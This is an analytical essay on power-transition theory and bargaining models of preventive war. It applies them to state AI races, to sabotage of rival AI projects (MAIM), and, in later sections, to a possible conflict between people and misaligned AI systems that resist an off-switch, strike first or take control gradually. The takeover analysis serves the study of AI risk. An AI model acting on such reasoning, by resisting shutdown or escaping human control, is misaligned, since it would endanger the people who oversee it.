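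The declining leader has a clearer reason to fight early, while it can still win. Tammen and his colleagues argued that it would refrain because breaking its own rules would alarm its allies. Levy finds this unpersuasive because allies who like the existing order would presumably fear a new dominant power more than a broken rule. He treats an attack by the challenger and a preventive attack by the leader as two separate routes from a transition to war. Fogg found in a thesis that the dissatisfied state does not usually start these wars, which supports Levy's view. The phoenix factor suggests that winning would gain the leader only a couple of decades, though a government facing a dangerous rival might accept that.

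In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) judged the whole power-transition research programme by a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He held that revisions to a theory are progressive if they lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. DiCicco and Levy considered the programme progressive overall and singled out Lemke's regional hierarchies as an improvement, but they saw signs of degeneration in its account of when power-transition wars begin, who starts them and why. In 2020, Levy still considered the timing of these wars unresolved.

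To explain why dominant states so often let a challenger grow, *Power transition in process* (Duan, 2025) argues that a dominant state may not be able to tell early on which rising state will become its challenger, particularly if the rising state accommodates it to avoid its hostility. Organski foresaw China's rise in the 1950s, when its economy was still very poor, but would not predict that it would end in a war with the United States (Kim and Gates, *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, 2015).

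## Fast shifts in power and preventive war

Organski expected war around the time a rising state overtakes the leader. In bargaining theory, the danger arises whenever a state expects to lose ground quickly, even if the two states are far from equal in power. In a *preventive war*, a declining state attacks because it would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy proposed that this motive depends on how fast a government expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is.

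### Why a promise may not be enough

A rising state could try to avoid such a war by offering its rival a generous share of the disputed goods, both now and in future. The obstacle is the commitment problem Fearon identified. No court will hold the rising state to the deal once it is stronger, and the declining state, knowing this, may prefer to fight.

This can happen even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that explanations based on uncertainty give an odd account of 1939. As Britain became surer of Hitler's aims, it became less willing to meet them. If it had fought only because it misjudged what he would settle for, better information should have led to a settlement. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler.

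Powell's condition for war compares what each side could get by fighting this year and next. Suppose two states divide an income every year. Let V be the present value of all that income, and let R(t) and D(t) be what the rising and the declining state could expect from a war at time t. The number δ, slightly below 1, is the value today of a dollar next year. War follows if

δR(t+1) − R(t) > V − [R(t) + D(t)]

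The left side is the increase in what the rising state could get by fighting. The right side is the surplus that the two states save by staying at peace.

The condition follows from the most that the rising state can credibly offer. It can give up all of this year's income, but next year it will accept no less than R(t+1), which leaves the declining state at most V − R(t+1) from then on. If this year's income plus the discounted value of that remainder is less than D(t), the declining state does better by attacking.

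As an example, two states could fight over a territory that yields $100 million a year. War would destroy a fifth of the territory's value and give the rest to the winner. Each year's income is worth 5 percent less than the previous year's, so the territory's present value, V, is $2 billion. The rising state's chance of winning will increase from 30 to 70 percent, either within a year or in equal steps over ten years.

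| $ million | Rise in one year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the condition, in the first year | 584 | 37 |
| Surplus from peace | 400 | 400 |
| Declining state's value of fighting now | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Most it could get from peace | 936 | 1,329 |
| Result | War | Peace |

When the rise takes ten years, the declining state can take the entire income for a decade and $44 million a year after that. The rising state prefers this to fighting at any point during the rise, because it will eventually receive $56 million a year, as much as it could then expect from a war. When the rise takes one year, the rising state can give up only one year's income before the terms change.

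If both governments care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the condition becomes simpler. Let c be the fraction of the value that war destroys and Δ the one-year rise in the rising state's chance of winning. War follows if

Δ > c/(1 − c)

With c at 0.2, the chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Colin Krainin has shown that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war. Powell's condition covers only the shift from one period to the next, so it is sufficient but not necessary for war. The ten-year rise in the example would lead to war if the two governments discounted next year's income by 1 percent instead of 5. The territory would then be worth $10 billion, and the declining state could expect $5.6 billion from fighting. The best peaceful deal, again the whole income for ten years and 44 percent of it afterwards, would be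 worth only about $4.9 billion. The declining state would therefore attack, even though no single year's shift comes close to meeting Powell's condition. At this discount rate, the same rise would cause war if it took up to 23 years, compared with four years at the higher rate. Speed matters because a slow rise gives the declining state time to collect its compensation, but that compensation counts for less when a government is thinking mainly about the long run.

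Powell applies the same reasoning to surprise attacks and to strategic territory. If striking first gives an advantage, a government that keeps negotiating passes up that advantage and lets its rival use it, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A state that gives up a mountain pass may also find its rival much stronger the following year. Powell cites the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938 as examples of such territory.

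He also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so even when the balance is stable, a government may decide that one war would be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union could "drive us to war" or to dictatorship.

### A model in which equality is not special

Kim and Morrow reached a different view of the speed of power shifts, though they agree that nothing in particular happens at parity. In their model, a rising state gains on a declining one from t = −1 to t = 1, and the two are equal at t = 0. At each moment the rising state can challenge the existing division, and the declining state can resist or give way. If it gives way, it has to keep conceding as it weakens. If it fights, the outcome of the war fixes the division for the rest of the period.

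Florida State University's *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, derives the moment when the declining state stops resisting. For a state that is neutral about risk, it is

t = 1 − √(12C/γ)

where C is the cost of war and γ is the rising state's relative growth rate. Suppose γ is 0.6. If a war would cost 2.5 percent of what the disputed goods are worth over the whole period, the declining state gives way exactly at equality. If it would cost 5 percent, the declining state gives way well before equality, at t = −0.41, and if it would cost 1 percent, it resists until t = 0.37. Equality matters only if the costs happen to put the turning point there.

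When the rising state grows faster, the declining state resists for longer, as in Powell's argument. But the rising state also has more reason to wait, because it will soon get concessions without a fight. Kim and Morrow calculate that a rising state is more willing to fight if it is growing slowly, tolerates risk, expects to lose little in a war or does badly under the status quo. War in their model requires both sides to be willing, so rapid growth makes one condition for war easier to meet and the other harder. That requirement fits a crisis in which the rising state can withdraw its demand, but not a surprise attack, in which the declining state can start a war against a rival that wanted to wait.

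The model's conclusions about attitudes to risk are less secure. Kim and Morrow generally find that a more risk-averse declining state resists for longer. The lecture notes use a different but equally reasonable formula for how the declining state values its share, and the result reverses over a wide range of values.

### Testing expected shifts

A test of preventive war needs a measure of what governments expected, which no dataset records. One shortcut is to use the change in power that followed. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, takes politically relevant pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 and tests whether a dispute was more likely to begin in the year before their relative CINC scores changed. Its measure of change runs from 0, for no change, towards 1. If one state is twice as strong as the other this year and 1.9 times as strong next year, the shift is 0.05, which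 is the median in the data. Disputes were more likely before larger shifts. The relation is statistically significant but so small that the chapter calls its practical effect negligible.

This is weak evidence against the theory, because the shifts are far too small. Starting from parity, a change of 0.05 raises one state's capability share from 0.50 to about 0.51. If a state's share equalled its chance of winning, Powell's condition in the earlier example would require a shift from parity to three to one within a year, a change of 0.67 on the chapter's measure. The small positive result is not strong evidence for the theory either. Governments often mobilise when they enter a dispute, so the dispute may have caused the next year's shift.

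Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), built a statistical model of future power and used its predictions to represent leaders' expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This test is closer to the theory than a test of the current balance, since it identifies which side should attack.

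To build a forecast of this kind, a researcher uses past data to estimate how a state's later capability depends on known facts such as its present capability and recent growth. The researcher then predicts the capability of both states in a pair, converts the two predictions into a chance of winning, and enters that figure in a regression on the start of wars. Each step adds error. If a state with a CINC score of 0.05 is growing by 3 percent a year and its rival stays at 0.10, the first state's share of their combined capability should rise from 33 to 37 percent in five years. But if the growth forecast could be wrong by two percentage points either way, the share could be anywhere from 34 to 39 percent, a range wider than the predicted change.

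Gibler found that measured capabilities rarely change much except during and after wars, so a forecast that repeats this year's score will usually do well. But it will fail in the unusual cases that matter for preventive war. Converting the scores into a chance of winning is also unreliable, because the usual capability ratio hardly predicts who wins disputes. And a government may expect a shift that the indicators cannot capture. For example, steel output and troop numbers don't show that a state is about to test a nuclear weapon.

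*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous, which suggests that a forecast of the average outcome may miss the danger. The model also predicts more war when governments pay higher interest on their debt, and an extension of Lemke's study of major-power pairs from 1816 to 1992 supports this second prediction. One possible reason is that a rising state can borrow against its future gains to compensate its rival today, and this borrowing costs more when interest rates are high.

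The initial gap may matter too. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts far ahead, and that transitions through parity are "not particularly problematic". Part of the argument is that a strong state expects war to destroy less of what is at stake. If war destroys 5 percent of that value instead of 20, the shift needed to cause war falls from 25 percentage points to about five. Schub also argues that people give extra weight to certainty, so a fall from 99 to 90 percent may trouble a government more than a fall from 60 to 51. Schub reports that statistical tests support the prediction. If the prediction is right, a looming shift is most dangerous in the pairs of states that Organski thought safest.

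### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare. A nuclear weapon can change the balance of power much faster than economic growth can, and rivals can often anticipate it, so nuclear programmes are probably the best available test of the preventive motive.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They were right to include abandoned plans, because a list of attacks alone would omit some very close calls. In the 1980s, for example, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute (Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the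 Spread of Nuclear Programs*).

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program if they thought that state might use the weapon or become more aggressive once it had one. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter them. A history of violent conflict between the two states strongly predicted an attack (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006), and other researchers have reproduced this estimate from the original data and code. If the model is a logistic regression, as is common for such data, past violence multiplied the odds of an attack by about 17. Because there are so few cases, the margin of error runs from about 2 to more than 100.

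Most nuclear programmes never came under attack, so a large expected shift in power is not enough to cause a war. The United States had no reason to fear what Britain would demand once it had a bomb. It did fear a Chinese bomb, and President Kennedy seriously considered using force, but American officials judged the military burden too great. Both cases fit the bargaining argument, in which a declining state attacks only if it expects worse treatment later and has an acceptable way of preventing it.

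A raid can take far fewer lives and resources than a war. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The attack doesn't count as a war in the COW data, so a study of wars would leave out one of the clearest cases of preventive force. But a raid usually only delays a programme, so it protects the attacker's position for less time than winning a war would.

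Unlike economic growth, a weapons programme is a choice that a government can be deterred from making. Debs and Monteiro, in *When do power shifts lead to war*, show that if rivals could see every such decision, there would be no war, because no state would start a programme that was certain to provoke an attack. If a programme might go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to start one, and its rivals may attack on suspicion. Their model also implies that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it will hit states that are not arming, because the threat has already deterred most of the states that would have armed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this description, since the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

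Events in Iran have since tested the statistical work. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They judged an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran struck each other directly in 2024. Israel then attacked Iran in June 2025, joined by the United States, and both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* notes that Iran was negotiating with Washington over its nuclear programme both times. Attacks during negotiations are consistent with a commitment problem, although the governments may just have been unable to agree on terms.

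The 2012 article was more accurate about whether strikes would work, warning that Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some perhaps unknown. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and a year later inspectors still could not establish what had happened to it, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought the remaining stock might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Even a very strong attacker may therefore fail to prevent the shift it fears, and the attack may give its target a better reason to seek the weapon.

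### The same gap, stable or about to change

The simple version of Powell's condition depends only on the coming change in the balance of power and the share of the value at stake that war would destroy, not on the current balance. The table applies it to five cases in which war destroys a fifth of that value and the change happens quickly.

| Balance of power | State A's chance of winning | Shift in percentage points | Result |
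|---|---|---|---|
| Stable parity | 50%, staying at 50% | 0 | Peace |
| Stable preponderance | 90%, staying at 90% | 0 | Peace |
| A is about to pull ahead | 50%, rising to 90% | 40 | B attacks |
| A is about to lose its lead | 90%, falling to 50% | 40 | A attacks |
| A's lead is about to widen | 90%, rising to 99% | 9 | Peace |

The last case is peaceful because the weaker state has little left to lose. A shift of nine points would cause war only if fighting destroyed less than about 8 percent of the value. A large lead that keeps growing may therefore be less dangerous than one that is about to appear or disappear.

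These results assume that the states can adjust the terms of peace whenever power changes. In Powell's earlier model, a stable gap in power can still be dangerous if the division of benefits does not match it.

A researcher who records only the capability ratio would put the first and third cases under parity and the other three under preponderance. If A attacked to save its lead in the fourth case, the researcher would record a war between very unequal states and count it as evidence that preponderance is dangerous, even though A would have stayed at peace if it had expected its lead to last.

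## What the findings can and cannot say about a very large AI capability gap

Very unequal pairs of states have had somewhat fewer conflicts than equal ones, but this does not show that a vast AI lead would be peaceful. A state about to pull far ahead in AI would resemble the state in Powell's model whose chance of winning a war is about to jump from 50 to 90 percent, and in that model its rival attacks first.

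The data are more relevant if a state holds the capability lead, because both parties would still have armies, borders and governments, like the states in the data. No case in the data resembles one in which an AI system is itself the stronger party, so only the theory can help there.

### A state in the lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its owner might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others completely. The paper compares this lead with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The comparison is imperfect because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and was helped by a smallpox epidemic.

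*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state would most likely gain a very large lead through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs a better one. A lead of a few months could then become one that nobody could close. Other states could not trust a promise to use that lead peacefully, and even allies would fear that the leading state might lose control of its AI. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and could probably carry out the threat, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, the laboratories have poor security and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

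Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). They want governments to make it more stable by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage and letting each other check for them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying its data centres or chip supply.

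In bargaining theory, the prospect of a very large AI capability gap is a commitment problem with a very large expected shift in power. Powell's condition suggests that a sudden shift would lead to war if Δ > c/(1 − c), where Δ is the change in a state's chance of winning and c is the share of the stakes that a war would destroy. A state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to almost nothing would therefore fight now if a war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. If a war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot change by more than 100 percentage points. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy that much. Sabotage would do far less damage, so it is the more likely response, although a sabotaged project can start again.

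Fearon doubts that AI would shift power this much between nuclear states. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) covers both artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence. He argues that to disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test. A rival worried about missile defences could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

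Fearon compares a conventional war between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. This is a strong argument against conquering nuclear states, but it does not apply to the more than 180 states without nuclear weapons. Preventive war depends on what governments expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis.

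Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This agrees with Schub's argument that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts far ahead. A later version of their study, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), finds the risk highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma here, because convincing governments that AI could be this powerful may itself make an attack more likely.

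### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), raise several objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja summarise. American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, so perhaps neither state will gain a decisive lead. Governments may also lack the foresight to act in time. Nuclear deterrence relies on dependable retaliation against a known attacker, but with sabotage the retaliation may not be dependable and the attacker may not be known.

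Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs no retaliation, because rivals would disrupt a project as soon as it threatened them. This is fair, but it makes MAIM a policy of preventive attack as much as of deterrence. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which even repeated strikes have not clearly ended.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anybody. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it loses little more by carrying on. If sabotage succeeded four times in five, a state that ignored the threat would still have a one in five chance of getting superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow that state down, because it would have to spend money on protection. They add that if it refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider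 stronger measures. Even if they are right, MAIM might only delay the conflict it is supposed to prevent when the state is determined.

The threat also depends on knowing what a rival is doing, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that MAIM is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Hidden weapons programmes pose the same problem in Debs and Monteiro's model. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race but warn that projects may become immune to covert sabotage. Governments would then have to threaten missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous.

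*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here I is the loss from acting, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when π is one half and 910 when π is one tenth. More destructive weapons raise D, which makes a first strike less attractive.

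In the model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate. It also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI, so holding back does not protect it from that disaster. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore restrains a state less than the prospect of a worse nuclear war. But the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, which Fearon disputes for nuclear states. A loser that kept its nuclear weapons could still threaten retaliation.

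The leading state could try to reassure its rivals instead of threatening sabotage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could promise not to use a decisive AI lead to threaten other countries' survival. Public promises and financial penalties are unlikely to be enough if the state later becomes vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders, or their aims, may also change. Measures that would make such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out would be more convincing, but some depend on technology that does not yet exist.

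Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain, as they probably would be. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would abuse such a lead. The expected fall in the rival's chance of winning is then 15 percent of the earlier 50-point fall, or 7.5 points. Under Powell's condition, the rival would fight only if a war would destroy less than about 7 percent of what is at stake, compared with a third when it was certain of the worst. Partial reassurance could therefore prevent a war.

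AI might also make promises easier to keep. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes that AI systems trusted by both governments could negotiate a binding deal. Even two sides with incompatible goals could prefer a lottery with suitable odds to a costly fight. The proposal would address the commitment problem, but each government would have to trust the AI systems with its survival. Such trust is least likely between rivals racing to build those systems.

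### An AI system as the stronger party

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies bargaining theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources and the AI side had an even chance of winning, it would prefer fighting to the status quo if it held less than 40 percent of the resources. As in Fearon's model, both sides would still prefer some divisions of the resources to war, and Goldstein gives three reasons why they might fail to agree on one.

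The two sides could disagree about who would win, because a score on an AI benchmark does not translate into a chance of victory and there would be no earlier war to learn from. For example, biological weapons might be useless against software. People who think AI systems can only ever be obedient tools would put their own chance of winning at 100 percent, making them even more confident than Russia was before its war with Japan.

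AI capabilities may also grow quickly and unpredictably, especially if AI systems help to improve themselves. People would have little reason to trust a promise from a party that might soon be much stronger. The main subjects of negotiation could make this worse because, as with the Golan Heights, any compromise would itself change the balance of power. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off-switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves.

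Goldstein's third reason concerns limits on a war once it has begun. Human enemies have often used obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, to avoid total war. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so neither side could offer the other equivalent protection. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore gains from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

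Goldstein suggests reducing the danger by measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions or even a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He deliberately leaves out systems far stronger than people. Bargaining models, he writes, have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap widens. His argument therefore applies only near parity and gives no reason to expect either peace or war across a vast gap.

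Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model people and misaligned AI systems (those with goals people do not want) as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems the basic legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. The two sides could then trade repeatedly in small amounts. They argue that the gains from this trade would far exceed the gains from war, as they often do between countries that depend on each other economically.

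This is plausible while AI systems need human work and could lose a war, but less so as the gap widens. If trade with people is worth 2 units a year to AI systems, and each year's income is worth 5 percent less than the previous year's, the trade is worth 40 units in total. A war that would gain them 30 but end the trade is then a bad choice. If better machines reduce the value of human work to half a unit a year, the trade is worth only 10 and the same war becomes attractive. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, but the benefit may be small. Courts would also struggle to enforce people's rights against a party stronger than the state behind the courts.

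In *Who Has Rights?*, the law professor Cass Sunstein rejects rights for AI on different grounds, arguing that an AI without emotions has no moral rights and should have no legal ones. This is a weak objection to Salib and Goldstein, who base their case on human safety, not the welfare of AI systems. Corporations have no emotions either, but they have rights because those rights are useful to people.

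Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about bargaining with much stronger systems. They think people could stop a hostile AI system only before it became superintelligent. Because both sides would know this, each might have a reason to strike first while the system was still less advanced, even if both preferred to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the choice as a game in which people can trust the system or try to shut it down, and the system can cooperate or fight. Peace is possible in this model, but once confrontation is worthwhile for the system, conflict is the only outcome in which neither side would want to change its choice. Giving AI systems something to lose could therefore help, but only if they have it before they can win a conflict safely.

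### Whether unequal pairs are a guide

Inferring from the peace between unequal states that a vast AI lead would be peaceful requires several assumptions, and the evidence for most of them is poor.

For the findings to apply, the gap would have to be within the range that researchers have observed. The most lopsided war on Gibler's list had a ratio of about 160:1. Larger ratios exist, but mainly between great powers and tiny states. Beyond the observed range, the prediction depends on the researcher's choice of formula. If a lead grows from 100:1 to 10,000:1, the odds of conflict fall by 45 percent in a model based on the logarithm of the ratio, with the illustrative coefficient of −0.3 used earlier. They fall by 0.3 percent in a model based on the capability share, with Gibler's distance-adjusted estimate of −0.304. A conflict in which an AI system is itself a party would be outside the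 observed range at any ratio.

Measured capability would also have to predict who wins. The usual index barely predicts who wins disputes between states, and it contains no measure of AI. A country could lead by a hundred to one in computing power and still be unable to invade North Korea, or it could have only a modest measured lead but possess one decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may draw different conclusions from the same facts. A large gap in real strength would then not make them agree about who would win.

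For these findings to apply to a very large AI capability gap, the unequal power itself would have to cause the peace. Many very unequal pairs of states, such as those that include the small islands in Gibler's data, have been peaceful because they were far apart and had nothing to fight about. The United States and China are already rivals, and they could go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI system would be in even closer contact with people, because it would run on their computers and control machines they depend on. Goldstein observes that distance, which weakens an army far from home, has no obvious equivalent in a conflict between people and AI. Peace between distant states such as Botswana and the United States is therefore poor evidence about either the US-China rivalry or relations between people and AI.

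The existing division of benefits would have to match the new balance of power. Unequal states have often had decades to reach such a match, but a sudden AI lead would upset it. In Powell's formula, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between a side's chance of winning, p, and its share of the benefits, q. The risk stays at 25 percent once the mismatch exceeds one half.

An AI system might have a 99 percent chance of winning (p = 0.99) and own almost nothing (q = 0.01). The mismatch would be 0.98 and the risk 25 percent. Raising its share to 20 percent, perhaps by granting it property, would leave the risk at 25 percent, because the mismatch would still be 0.79. At parity (p = 0.5), the same concession would lower the risk from 25 to 21 percent. In this model, modest rights reduce the risk more if they are granted before an AI system becomes overwhelmingly strong.

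A low q gives a system a reason to fight only if its goals conflict with people's, so the formula applies only to such a system. A system that shared its developers' goals would have no reason to fight for a larger share, even if it legally owned nothing.

Capabilities would have to change slowly enough for the two sides to renegotiate. Gibler found very few large yearly changes in states' capabilities, so his data are weak evidence about a gap that opens within months. The best evidence on sudden shifts comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. But a lead that had stopped growing could be stable if the two sides had adjusted the division of benefits to match it.

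Finally, the findings assume that the stronger side risks real losses by fighting. Even very strong states have risked soldiers, money and years of occupation, which gave them a reason to leave weaker states something. Powell's formula assumes that the stronger side's losses from war could be anything from zero to the entire value at stake. Of all the assumptions, this one fails most clearly for a vast AI lead. A state with automated weapons would lose few soldiers, and an AI system might lose almost nothing.

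The table repeats the calculation for p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, with a lower maximum cost to the stronger side in each row. The cost to the weaker side can still be anything from 0 to 1, and the weaker side makes an offer to avoid war.

| Highest possible cost to the stronger side | Chance of war | Average share the weaker side's offer leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
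| 0.01 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The bargaining model supports the prediction that a vast lead would be peaceful, but in the model the chance of war falls to almost nothing because the weaker side gives up nearly all of its goods. It starts with 99 percent of the total. When the stronger side might suffer badly in a war, the weaker side can keep about a quarter by gambling that its opponent will accept a low offer. Once the stronger side has almost nothing to lose from a war, making a low offer means certain defeat for the weaker side.

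Other assumptions in the model are doubtful too. It holds p constant, although an AI system or a leading state might still be growing stronger. It assumes that concessions do not affect the balance of power, although giving an AI system more computing power would make it stronger. It treats both sides as neutral about risk, but people facing extinction would hardly value a 1 percent chance of survival 1 percent as much as certain survival. It also assumes that an agreed division will last, which requires the stronger party either to keep its word or to still have something to lose. Correcting these assumptions would not always move the risk of war in the same direction, so neither the 25 percent nor the 0.25 percent figure is a forecast.

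### Peace is not safety

The war data show whether states fought, but not what the weaker one gave up to avoid fighting. In June 1940, the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and occupied them almost without resistance, and by August it had annexed all three. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars omits these conquests because there was no sustained fighting. A study of wars would therefore count the Soviet Union and each Baltic state as a pair at peace under preponderance in 1940. The pairs then disappear from the data until 1991, because states that have lost their independence no longer count as members of the system.

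Even the data on militarized disputes omit concessions made before any threat, so a state that let its powerful neighbour choose its government, write its laws and take its resources for fifty years could be recorded as at peace throughout.

Safety means that the weaker side keeps its life, its freedom and a reasonable share of what it values. Testing whether preponderance makes weak states safe would require measuring whether they kept their territory, independence and control over their own policies, and whether their people survived. The studies of parity and war do not attempt this. The low rates of conflict they find between unequal states could mean that weak states are secure, that they obey, or that the two sides have no contact.

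The difference is even greater if the stronger party is an AI system. People could lose control without any fighting, by gradually handing over decisions until they could no longer take them back. A system that had no goal of harming anyone might still use resources that people needed, and either outcome would be counted as peace in the conflict data.

### What does carry over

An expected change in power can be more dangerous than the gap itself, and of all the findings this one carries over best to a contest between states. It rests more on theory and on attacks on nuclear programmes than on the pairwise statistics, but it applies directly to a state that is about to gain or lose a decisive AI lead. The danger would probably be greatest before the gap opened, while the rival could still prevent it.

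The record also gives little reason to expect a large lead alone to reduce conflict much. The effect of the power ratio is small and, on Hegre's results, a state that grows stronger may face more conflict even as its lead widens.

A weak state can be secure without matching its opponent if it can do serious harm to an attacker. North Korea relies on nuclear weapons for this, and a state that fell behind in AI might do the same. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a related policy for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rapidly improving enemy forces, so that it could avoid disaster whoever led the race. This seems safer than relying on a rival's restraint or on sabotage, because it does not give either side a reason to strike first. The defences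 would still have to keep pace with the threat.

None of the statistical estimates apply when the stronger party is an AI system, but the logic of bargaining still does. A deal is more likely to last if both sides can observe each other's strength, if neither expects a sudden change, and if each would lose something by breaking it. People can still influence all three conditions while AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. Once a system no longer needs people and they can no longer harm it, it has no bargaining reason to leave them anything.
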